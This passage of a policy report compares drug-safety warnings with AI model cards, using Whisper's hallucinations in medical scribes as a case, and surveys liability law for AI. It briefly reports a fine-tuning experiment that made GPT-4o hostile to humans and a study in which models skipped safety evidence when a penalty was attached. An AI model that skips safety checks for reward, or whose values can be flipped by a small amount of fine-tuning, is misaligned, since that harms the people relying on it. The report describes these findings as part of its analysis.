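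Perhaps each doctor saw only part of a patient's treatment. A second study, described by Worst Pills, Best Pills, suggests that this explains half of the problem at most. It examined 131,485 cisapride prescriptions written after the first warnings appeared on the label, and found 4,414 that overlapped with a drug the label ruled out. In half of those cases, the same doctor had prescribed both drugs. (The overall rate, 3.4%, is much lower than Smalley and colleagues' figures partly because it counts prescriptions instead of patients and leaves out dangerous illnesses.)

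In March 2000, the manufacturer of cisapride decided, in consultation with the FDA, to end general access to the drug in the US (Pharmaceutical Online, 2000). Several label revisions had not made it safe enough. Doctors could still contact the company about severely ill patients who might need it.

### Which warnings worked

Other warnings were more effective. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings on 16 drugs or drug classes and sorted the warnings by what the FDA had asked doctors to do.

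| FDA's advice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monitor patients more closely, for example with blood tests | No large or lasting change, and repeating the advice added little |
| Do not prescribe two drugs together | Gradual declines, mostly after more than a year or repeated warnings |
| Do not use the drug in a particular group | Use fell in that group, but also in others |
| Take care in general | Results varied widely |

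Doctors were more likely to respond to a warning when it was specific, when the FDA repeated it and when they had another drug to prescribe. They also changed what they gave new patients more readily than what existing patients were taking. An AI developer should therefore try to reach companies while they are still choosing a model. A company that has already built its product has to pay for any change, and may have no good substitute.

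Some of the studies behind these findings are weak because they only compare prescribing before and after a warning, so they attribute to the warning any decline that was already under way. An interrupted time series is a better design. It follows prescribing over many months and tests whether the trend changed when the warning came out. *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on clinical practice* (Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues, 2012) found that studies with this design reported more mixed effects.

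Antipsychotics increase the risk of stroke and death in older people with dementia, but doctors often prescribed them to control difficult behaviour. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) used the better design to compare two British warnings about similar risks, following prescribing in 87 Scottish general practices from 2001 to 2011.

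In March 2004, the UK regulator sent every prescriber a letter marked "Urgent message". It told doctors to stop using two drugs for dementia patients and asked them to review every dementia patient on drugs of that type. The share of dementia patients on any antipsychotic immediately dropped by 5.9 percentage points. That share had been rising by 0.6 points a quarter before the letter, and it barely rose afterwards.

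In March 2009, the regulator extended the warning to all antipsychotics, but published it in a bulletin with limited circulation. The regulator advised caution before starting treatment but didn't ask doctors to review existing patients. Prescribing did not drop immediately but then declined slowly, from 18.4% of patients to 13.5% two years later. Doctors started fewer patients on the drugs but did not take more patients off them.

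The letter may have worked faster because its instructions were clearer and it was delivered more widely, but the study doesn't show which mattered more. The risk was also newly reported in 2004 and familiar by 2009, and other guidance on the subject came out around the time of the second warning. An AI developer could still easily copy both features by emailing every API customer, naming the affected version and asking each company to rerun a particular test.

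But specific advice does not always have the intended effect. Regulators in Australia and the UK warned that pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, might cause bladder cancer, and described which patients were most at risk. Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues found in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories* that use fell substantially over the next 11 months, but not selectively among those patients. Doctors seem to have taken in the general warning but not the details about who was most at risk.

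*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of the leaflets that come with medicines, found that redesigned leaflets made information easier to find, and that numbers gave patients a more realistic idea of risk than words such as "common". But none of the comparative studies it included directly showed fewer medication errors or injuries. Making a model card easier to use removes one obstacle, but the developer would still need to check whether customers build safer products.

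### When people avoid a product they need

The FDA's boxed warning about suicidal thoughts in young people who take antidepressants was supposed to make doctors monitor those patients more closely. Soumerai and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found 34 studies of outcomes after the warning, 11 of which had sufficiently strong designs. Only one of the 11 measured monitoring, and it found no evidence of an increase.

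Several studies found that young people received less care. Doctor visits for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, according to The Hospitalist. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs and deaths by suicide then rose. Soumerai and colleagues think the FDA should reconsider the warning.

The influential study *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used insurance claims from 11 US health plans covering 7.5 million people, and found that antidepressant use among the young fell by 24% to 31% after the warnings and press coverage (reported in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2014). Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a sign of suicide attempts, increased, but completed suicides did not change.

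Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, reject the claim that the warning did harm. They point out that about a third of the US poisonings used to measure suicide attempts are not attempts, and that the measure misses most attempts. They also note that antidepressant use in Lu and colleagues' data changed by less than one percentage point. That is compatible with a large relative drop, since a fall from 2.5% of young people to 1.8% is a drop of 28% but only 0.7 percentage points. But the small absolute change makes a large effect on suicide attempts harder to believe.

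Spielmans and colleagues also criticise an earlier study that blamed the boxed warning for a rise in youth suicides across 2004. The FDA did not issue that warning until October 2004, although it had published advisories in 2003. Spielmans and colleagues add that the controlled trials, which are better at ruling out other causes, support the warning itself.

The evidence that young people received less treatment is stronger than the evidence that more of them died as a result. Soumerai also co-wrote Lu and colleagues' study, so the review and the study are not fully independent. Psychiatrists and regulators still disagree. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) concludes that antidepressants appear to protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among the young.

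A week before that article appeared, the UK's medicines regulator announced a new boxed warning for patient leaflets, stressing that the aim "is not to discourage use" (MHRA, 2026). It expects a card in or on each box to explain how and when to get help, and from 2027 patients will receive a separate leaflet on benefits and risks at the first appointment where they discuss antidepressants. This is a sensible response to the American experience, because it gives worried patients something to do other than stop taking the drug.

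Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, is another drug that doctors may have avoided too much. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications*, a study of the US veterans' health system, found that prescribing fell after FDA warnings about the drug and that the decline may have harmed public health. The researchers could not separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from that of the health system's own guidance. In 2016, the FDA removed the boxed warning about psychiatric side effects after a trial with more than 8,000 participants found no significant increase in them.

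An AI developer that exaggerates a risk could do similar damage. If a hospital abandoned a good translation tool because of a vague warning about medical use, some patients might have to rely on a relative to interpret.

### Whisper in the clinic

OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but the warning had little visible effect on one large group of users. Burke and Schellmann reported that many hospitals and clinics had adopted Nabla's Whisper-based scribe by October 2024.

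By then, researchers had shown what could go wrong. Koenecke and colleagues tested recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They looked for phrases or sentences that did not exist in any form in the audio, so they did not count ordinary misheard words.

Koenecke and colleagues classed text that Whisper invented as harmful if it described violence, made false associations or implied false authority, for instance by imitating a video presenter's sign-off. One speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". Another mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added that they were Black.

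Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of those of people without it. It invented text more often when a larger share of the recording contained no speech, and people with aphasia often pause for longer. Whisper could therefore make more errors for a hospital's stroke patients than for its other patients, even if the average rate looked acceptable.

Other users reported far higher rates to Burke and Schellmann. A University of Michigan researcher who studied public meetings found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts. This could still be consistent with the lower figures, because a meeting is much longer than a snippet, so its transcript is more likely to contain some invented text.

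Nabla told Burke and Schellmann that it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem, and that no model is perfect. Nabla had fine-tuned Whisper, so its version may hallucinate more or less often than Koenecke and colleagues measured. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, worried that errors could not be caught because Nabla's tool erased the recordings.

Whisper is still widely used. In 2024, people downloaded one recent version about 4.2 million times in a month. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, reports that the large-v3 version now has about 4.6 million monthly downloads, against 568,000 for the nearest open rival. Zolkepli attributes this partly to Whisper working in 99 languages and having a licence that allows commercial use, whereas two accurate competitors cover only 25 languages. Doctors dropped risky drugs faster when they had an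 alternative, and many companies outside Europe have no good alternative to Whisper.

Whisper also still produces text when there is no speech. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 42 clips of silence with faint background noise, and it produced words for 61.9% of them. It did the same for 97% of clips of music without speech. Other studies report different rates, partly because they use different audio and count different things. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech.

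Zolkepli's results also show why "we fine-tuned it" is an incomplete answer. A group in Malaysia had fine-tuned a version of Whisper on data that included recordings without speech. The new model produced words for only 16.7% of the silent clips. Other clips contained real speech with phrases that Whisper often invents. The new model transcribed only 41.1% of these phrases correctly, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also produced no text for 58% of clips of repeated speech. A medical scribe built on a model like this might invent fewer medicines but leave out a patient's "no, no, no".

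Zolkepli then trained Whisper to leave silent recordings blank and to write down the same stock phrases when they occurred in synthetic speech. The best version produced words for 2.4% of the silent clips and got 82.7% of the spoken phrases right. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, so a hospital could not rely on it without further checks. But Zolkepli was able to reduce the failure because it had been described precisely. Advice to avoid high-risk domains could not have made that possible.

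### What the hospital needed to know

OpenAI advised on whether to use Whisper, but a hospital that had already decided to buy an AI scribe needed to know how to tell a safe one from a dangerous one. Several organisations each had part of that information.

| What the hospital needed to know | Who knew or could find out |
|---|---|
| The model can invent whole sentences as well as mishear words | OpenAI, which disclosed it in the model card |
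| Silences make this more likely, so some patients are at greater risk | Koenecke and colleagues, who published it in 2024 |
| How often Nabla's version invents text in a consultation, and how often it omits real speech | Nabla |
| How often clinicians approve a note without noticing an invention | Nabla and the hospital, if they kept some recordings |

The last row matters most, because Nabla's defence rested on clinicians checking every note. In drug safety, requests for closer monitoring have had the least lasting effect. A tired doctor may read the twentieth note of a clinic less carefully than the first, and can easily miss an invented sentence in fluent English. Nabla also told Burke and Schellmann that the requirement for clinicians to approve notes "could change".

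OpenAI's warning may have led other companies to choose a different model, and reporters looking for hospitals that used Whisper would not have found those companies. Nobody has compared similar companies that did and didn't see the warning, so its effect is unknown. The case does show that a company can know about a failure and still sell a product that makes the failure hard to detect.

The original researchers now also want better testing. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) call for audits that involve the affected community, using people with aphasia as their example.

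### Tests of AI documentation

In November 2022, Liang, Rajani and colleagues wrote model cards for 42 popular Hugging Face models that had little or no documentation (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024). Each card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged almost 600 words. The researchers compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

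They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch, but with so few models, the rise in the second batch could also be due to chance.

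Even if the increase was real, it measures popularity rather than safe use. A good card might reassure people who would have used the model safely anyway, or attract people with unsuitable uses who never read the section on limitations. To find out whether cards make use safer, researchers would have to follow the companies that downloaded each model and check whether they tested for the failures listed on its card.

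A smaller experiment came closer to this. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberately included ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. Those engineers opened it and mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others.

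This is encouraging because it suggests that engineers read documentation when it is in front of them. But these engineers were in a study, with no product deadline, and the experiment measured what they noticed rather than what they would do about it. Nabla, for example, used Whisper even though it had noticed that the model hallucinated.

Warnings inside a chatbot's answers reach users more directly, but developers can remove them without anyone's permission. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave medical questions and images to models released over several years and looked for statements that the model could not replace a doctor. The share of answers to written questions with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to under 1% for 2025 models. For medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023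 to about 1% in 2025.

The study did not measure whether the disclaimers had protected anyone. Users may well have learned to skip them, since they appeared with good and bad answers alike. Still, a company that built a health service on an older model and relied on the disclaimers as a safeguard could have lost them in an update. Such a company should add its own warning and show it only with answers where a mistake would be dangerous.

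### When the reader is an AI agent

Companies increasingly let AI agents write software, so an agent may be the first to see a model card. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested whether models look at safety evidence when they don't have to. In simulated decisions about healthcare, fraud, cybersecurity and other fields, a model could launch a system immediately or first inspect evidence about it, such as a safety report.

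When a report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. All four models are now out of date. They were much more likely to inspect the report when the possible problem was severe. Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% had much less effect, changing the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points.

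A points penalty made the models less likely to inspect the evidence. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected it when there was no penalty and inspecting created no further duties. With a penalty of 60 points, against a reward of 100 for a successful launch, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3.

Skipping the evidence could sometimes be the right choice in the game. A failed launch lost 150 points and a cancelled one lost nothing, so if every problem led to failure, buying the evidence saved an average of 150 points multiplied by the chance of a problem, before the 60-point fee. At a 10% chance, that is 15 points, which is less than the fee. At 70%, it is 105 points, which is more. A model that gives little weight to the probability will therefore sometimes buy evidence it should skip and sometimes skip evidence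 it should buy.

Tafveez did not test model cards, and an agent choosing a speech model may not treat the card as safety evidence. But the results suggest describing the most severe failures where an agent will find them quickly, perhaps in a short file that comes with the model. Once the models it tested had seen a finding that called for a halt, they responded correctly in at least 88% of cases. A developer could also make its agents read that file before they install anything.

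### Are companies better readers than consumers?

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring businesses to disclose information usually fail. Lawmakers like these laws because they seem to help people and cost the government little. But people taking out a mortgage, having an operation or accepting a software licence often don't read the disclosures, can't understand them or don't know how to use them. Nobody has time to read all of these documents, even if each one looks reasonable alone.

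There is good evidence that few consumers read software licences. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. If downstream companies treat model cards the same way, a longer card would mainly give developers proof that they had disclosed the model's failures.

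An obvious objection is that model cards have a different audience. A scribe company has engineers who understand error rates. It chooses a model perhaps once a year, so it can spend a week on the documents, and one careful reader can protect thousands of patients who will never see the card. Unlike a person signing a mortgage, the company can also test what it reads.

But doctors are expert readers too, and many still prescribed cisapride to patients who should not have had it. Expertise helps people understand a warning, but they also need the time and incentive to act on it. A company already selling a product has a strong motive to decide that a warning doesn't apply to it, and a phrase like "high-risk domains" makes that easy. A failure rate for recordings with long silences is harder to dismiss, because a hospital can ask how often the company's product fails on such recordings.

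Companies have one large advantage over doctors. A scribe company can write code once that removes long silences from every recording before transcription, whereas a doctor had to remember cisapride's dangerous combinations for every patient. But the code has to prevent the error rather than just flag it. Hospital software has long alerted doctors to dangerous prescriptions, and van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. If a scribe marked every doubtful sentence in yellow, doctors might soon approve the yellow sentences as quickly as the rest.

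## Who is responsible when a model fails outside its stated limits?

Suppose an AI scribe adds a medicine to a patient's notes, the doctor signs the note without noticing the error, and the patient takes the medicine and has a stroke. The model's developer had advised against medical use, but the scribe company used the model anyway, and the hospital bought the scribe. The developer, the scribe company, the hospital and the doctor can each blame one of the others. American courts have dealt with similar disputes over drugs since the 1960s, and they usually settle them by giving the doctor a special role.

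### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

A US manufacturer must generally warn people about dangers it knows of or should know of. Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug company can usually meet this duty by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug, even if the patient never hears about the danger. If the company warned doctors properly and one of them ignored the warning, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but probably not against the company. According to Hall's *Reimagining the Learned Intermediary Rule for the New Pharmaceutical Marketplace*, legal scholars have long argued about the rule, but courts have been reluctant to weaken it.

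Courts justify the learned intermediary rule partly by what doctors know. *Conning the IADC Newsletters* quotes a 1974 ruling, *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, in which the judges called prescribing "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". *Current Applications & Limitations on the Learned Intermediary Rule* quotes a California court that gave more practical reasons: patients could not evaluate highly technical information and might refuse a drug they needed, and the manufacturer had "no sure way to reach the patient".

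Yet the drug company lost the 1974 case. A nurse at a Texas public clinic had given a baby an oral polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. No doctor had weighed the risk for that child, so the judges held that the company should have made sure a warning reached the parents. Some courts have made further exceptions for birth control pills and, in New Jersey, for drugs that companies advertise directly to patients.

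In 2016, Arizona's highest court adopted a version of the rule that includes this limit, according to Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*. The company must warn the health professionals who can reduce the risk, but if it has reason to know that none will be able to, it must warn the patient. West Virginia's highest court went further in 2007, when Chief Justice Davis wrote that drug companies had the same duty to warn consumers as any other manufacturer. The state's legislature reversed this in 2016.

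A doctor's role also includes passing warnings on to patients. In 2024, the California Supreme Court gave patients a new way to prove that a poor warning caused their injury, according to Winston & Strawn's *Product Liability & Mass Torts Digest*. A patient can now do this by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a sensible patient would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor would still have recommended it.

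### Does anyone play the doctor's part for AI?

The reasons for the rule fit the companies and people who use AI models unevenly.

| Reason for relying on a doctor | Downstream provider | Hospital and its doctors | Consumer using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the training to judge the risk | In software, but perhaps not in medicine | In medicine, but seldom in AI | Usually not |
| Holds a professional licence | No | The doctors do | No |
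| Knows the person at risk | No | Yes | Yes, but may not know which facts matter |
| Judges each use separately | No, it designs the product once | The doctor checks each note | Yes, without expert help |
| Receives the maker's warning | Usually, if it reads the model card | Only if the provider passes it on | Only what the app displays |

A downstream provider is more like a factory that buys a dangerous raw material than like a doctor. US law has a separate rule for such buyers, which the California Supreme Court applied in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). A supplier can leave it to a knowledgeable buyer to warn people further down the chain, but only if the supplier actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to do so. Special Electric had supplied a particularly dangerous type of asbestos to Johns-Manville, a manufacturer that knew a great deal about asbestos in general. That general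 knowledge was not enough to clear Special Electric, because Johns-Manville might not have known how much more dangerous this type was.

The same reasoning would make it hard for an AI developer to rely on common knowledge that models hallucinate. Nabla knew that Whisper hallucinated. But if a developer had discovered that long silences made the problem much worse and hadn't disclosed it, the developer would be in a similar position to Special Electric.

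A hospital doctor comes closer to the learned intermediary, because doctors are trained and licensed and know the patient. But doctors choose the drugs they prescribe, while hospital managers may choose the AI scribe, and the doctor may not know which model it uses. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) lists specialised knowledge of a drug's risks and benefits as one premise of the learned intermediary rule, and few doctors have comparable knowledge of speech models. A doctor who remembers the consultation might notice a medicine the scribe invented, but if nobody has passed on the developer's warning and the recording is gone, the doctor is poorly placed to reduce the risk.

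When a consumer asks a chatbot about symptoms, there is no intermediary. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Courts have not established whether either allegation is true. If the allegations are true, no doctor stood between the chatbot and the patient, so the argument for warning someone other than the user fails.

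### When the maker advised against the use

To win a failure-to-warn case, an injured person must generally show that the company knew or should have known of a danger, that its warning was missing or inadequate, and that a better one would have prevented the harm. The company may still be liable if the person used the product in a way it did not intend, because manufacturers must take account of misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as people standing on chairs.

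In *McNeil v. Wyeth* (2006), a federal appeals court considered a drug label much like OpenAI's advice on Whisper. The label, for the stomach medicine metoclopramide, stated that nobody had evaluated treatment for longer than 12 weeks and that the company could not recommend it. The drug can cause uncontrollable movements, and the patient had taken it for more than a year. The court still let her case go ahead, because the company knew doctors often prescribed the drug for more than 12 weeks, and a jury could find that the label understated the danger of doing so.

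An AI developer should conclude from this case that it can safely say "we have not tested this use" only while that is all it knows about the use. Once the developer learns that many customers use the model that way and that the model fails in a particular way, it needs to tell them about the failure.

OpenAI has relied on misuse as a defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company for wrongful death, design defects and failure to warn. OpenAI responded that he had misused the chatbot, had a history of mental health problems and had ignored its repeated suggestions to seek help, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

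A ban in the terms of use may help a developer argue that the user was partly to blame. But the ban is weak evidence that the use was unforeseeable, because companies rarely forbid uses they have not thought of. A developer that bans medical use also has a weak case for calling that use unforeseeable once it learns from the news that 30,000 clinicians are using a product built on its model.

### US cases against AI developers

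US courts have not yet decided how any of this applies to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of an app that lets users talk to invented characters after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

Lawyers still disagree about what the judge decided. The Tech Justice Law Project, which brings cases of this kind, reads the decision as holding that the company's language model is a product under product liability law. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The order was narrower than the Project's reading, since it treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about ideas expressed in it. The judge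 also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. This makes *Garcia* unusually relevant to developers whose models end up in other companies' products, but the case settled with most of their questions unanswered.

A San Francisco judge is now handling many of the suits against OpenAI together. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most of the plaintiffs claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. In one case, the family alleges that ChatGPT's humanlike design hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support, and that OpenAI failed to warn of this (McGuireWoods, 2025).

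OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the court agrees, the families could not use strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. They would have to prove that OpenAI was negligent. The question was still open at the start of December.

A separate federal suit over a killing also includes a claim of strict liability for failure to warn. In April 2026, the judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit, but he decided only that it could run alongside a similar state case (Courthouse News Service). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

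State governments are suing OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. The October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and the examples of harm include dangerous medical advice (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive under consumer protection law (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). These cases depend largely on what OpenAI told the public, so the limits on drug promotion are a closer parallel than the duty to warn.

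Nearly all of these suits concern OpenAI's own chatbot. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would make it easier for an injured patient to sue the developer of the model behind an AI scribe, but a court would still need to divide responsibility among the developer, the scribe company and the hospital.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has answered more of these questions in advance. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

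The directive also covers component makers. If a defective speech model makes an AI scribe defective and a patient is injured as a result, the patient can claim full compensation from either the scribe company or the model's developer. Whichever company pays can try to recover money from the other. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the scribe's design, for instance because the scribe company had removed a safeguard that the model needed. Neither company can use its terms of service to avoid liability to the patient.

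When courts decide whether a product was defective, they will consider its instructions and warnings as well as its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. A tired doctor's failure to notice a sentence the model invented might well count. According to the directive's preamble, a company cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, so a developer cannot make an unsafe model legally safe by attaching a longer model card.

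The directive has large gaps, however. It covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, so an applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool would have to rely on other laws. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a scribe company builds an open-source model of this kind into its product, it can be liable for the model's defects even though the developer is not.

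### Who answers for a modified model

Nabla fine-tuned Whisper before selling it to hospitals, which makes it harder to say whose model failed. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it also becomes a manufacturer, but is not liable for defects in parts the changes did not affect.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, apply this to AI. Their ranking of ways to adapt a model starts with writing instructions for it and adjusting its settings, then moves to giving it documents to search, fine-tuning it, and using its answers to train a smaller model. They argue that the more a company changes, the more responsibility it should bear for the result. They would judge whether a modification is substantial by the computing power used and an assessment of whether it creates or increases risks. A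 company that made a substantial modification would become both a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the directive.

Assessing risk is essential, because the computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile to humans with 6,000 training examples, which required far less computing power than the European Commission's threshold of a third of that used to train the original model. If courts looked only at computing power, a company that did the same might not count as having substantially modified the model.

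Hacker and Holweg think the original developer should generally not be liable for risks that arise only from a customer's use, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations. They also recommend keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can find out who caused a failure. If the original does not misbehave under standard test conditions, they think it is reasonable to blame the customer's changes or use.

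That conclusion would sometimes be unfair. Whisper might pass a standard test in which nobody pauses for long, and then invent a medicine when a stroke patient pauses. Investigators should run both the original model and the fine-tuned one on the recording that caused the failure, or on similar recordings if it no longer exists. If both models invent medicines at about the same rate, fine-tuning probably didn't cause the failure.

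A company can also take on new duties without altering the model. Under the AI Act, anyone who gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Deployers of such systems must follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as Teichmann explains. The original provider must help the new one and share information with it, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This creates a bad incentive, because a provider can avoid a duty to explain how its system fails by writing a blanket ban, even if it expects customers to ignore the ban.

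### What is a general-purpose model for?

Someone has to decide what a model's intended use is before any other use can count as outside it. In the US, the FDA's decision about intended use can determine whether software counts as a medical device. The agency considers the manufacturer's claims and actions, including how it designs and distributes the product. As with drugs, the FDA does not infer an intended use from the company's knowledge alone that customers use the product that way.

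FDA guidance from 1998 covers companies that want to add a more specific use to a medical device cleared for a general one. The maker of a surgical instrument could make increasingly specific claims: that it cuts, that it cuts soft tissue, that it removes liver tumours, or that removing the tumours with it helps patients live longer. The company may need new evidence for a specific use, particularly if that use adds risks or the company claims it improves patients' outcomes.

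A similar series for a language model might start with summarising text, then move to summarising consultations, choosing which patients need a specialist, and finally reducing deaths from sepsis. Developers of general-purpose models have a reason to stop at summarising text, because that claim attracts hospitals along with other customers and doesn't make the model a medical device.

A product's design can suggest a more specific purpose than its developer admits. Reed Smith's *AI Enters the Exam Room* describes a feature, introduced by a major AI company in early 2026, that lets users upload their medical records, add data from wellness apps and ask questions about their health. OpenAI launched a feature of this kind in January 2026 and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A regulator might reasonably question whether someone with a worrying test result would use it for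 anything else.

The FDA has shown little interest in pursuing this. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, indicated in January 2026 that the agency would not try to police chatbots such as ChatGPT that only provide information. The agency also loosened its guidance on software that helps health professionals make decisions. US law exempts some of that software from device regulation if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Gerke had criticised the 2022 version of the guidance for seeming to conflict with the law and creating safety concerns.

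Like the learned intermediary rule, that exemption depends on a trained person between the software and the patient, and it doesn't cover advice given directly to patients. In practice, a general chatbot with a disclaimer can avoid the FDA's scrutiny, while a company that openly sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals may need the agency's clearance. Consumers therefore get the least protection when no professional is there to catch a mistake. This is partly why product liability suits matter more in the US.

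### How liability changes what companies disclose

In September 2026, several US senators from both parties proposed making AI companies liable for the misuse of their models, arguing that liability would give the companies more incentive to prevent harm (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The effect on warnings is less predictable, because a company that fears lawsuits may warn customers clearly, warn them about everything, or avoid writing anything down.

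*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) illustrates the pressure for clearer warnings. Diana Levine lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected a nausea drug in a way that let it enter an artery. The label mentioned the danger but did not rule out the method. The US Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favour against Wyeth, the drug's maker. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label protected it from liability, but the Court found that the company could have strengthened the warning itself. Six months later, the FDA required a boxed warning about the danger, but it cited reports of tissue injuries, so the ruling may not have been the cause.

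In August 2025, on the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A company building a tutoring or companion app can act on this warning by testing long conversations or ending them sooner. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the lawsuit prompted the statement.

There is also evidence that drug labels carry too many warnings. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) counted the adverse reactions on more than 5,600 US labels and found an average of about 70 per label, with 525 on one label. A doctor can't keep 70 possible reactions in mind for every drug, and the serious ones are easier to miss in a long list. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for these lists, but we can't tell from the count whether it or something else, such as FDA rules, is responsible.

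AI developers have so far protected themselves with vague warnings more often than with long ones. "Do not use in high-risk domains" covers as many possible lawsuits as a list of 500 failures and takes less work to write. The threat of liability has also not led to more warnings everywhere. Sharma and colleagues found that medical disclaimers had almost disappeared from chatbots' answers by 2025.

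**Silence about bad results is harder to measure**, but drug companies have certainly withheld them. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the antidepressant trials registered with the FDA with those published in journals. Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials with positive results. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a form that made them look positive. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to withholding safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia from the FDA. Protecting sales was probably at least as strong a motive in these cases as avoiding lawsuits.

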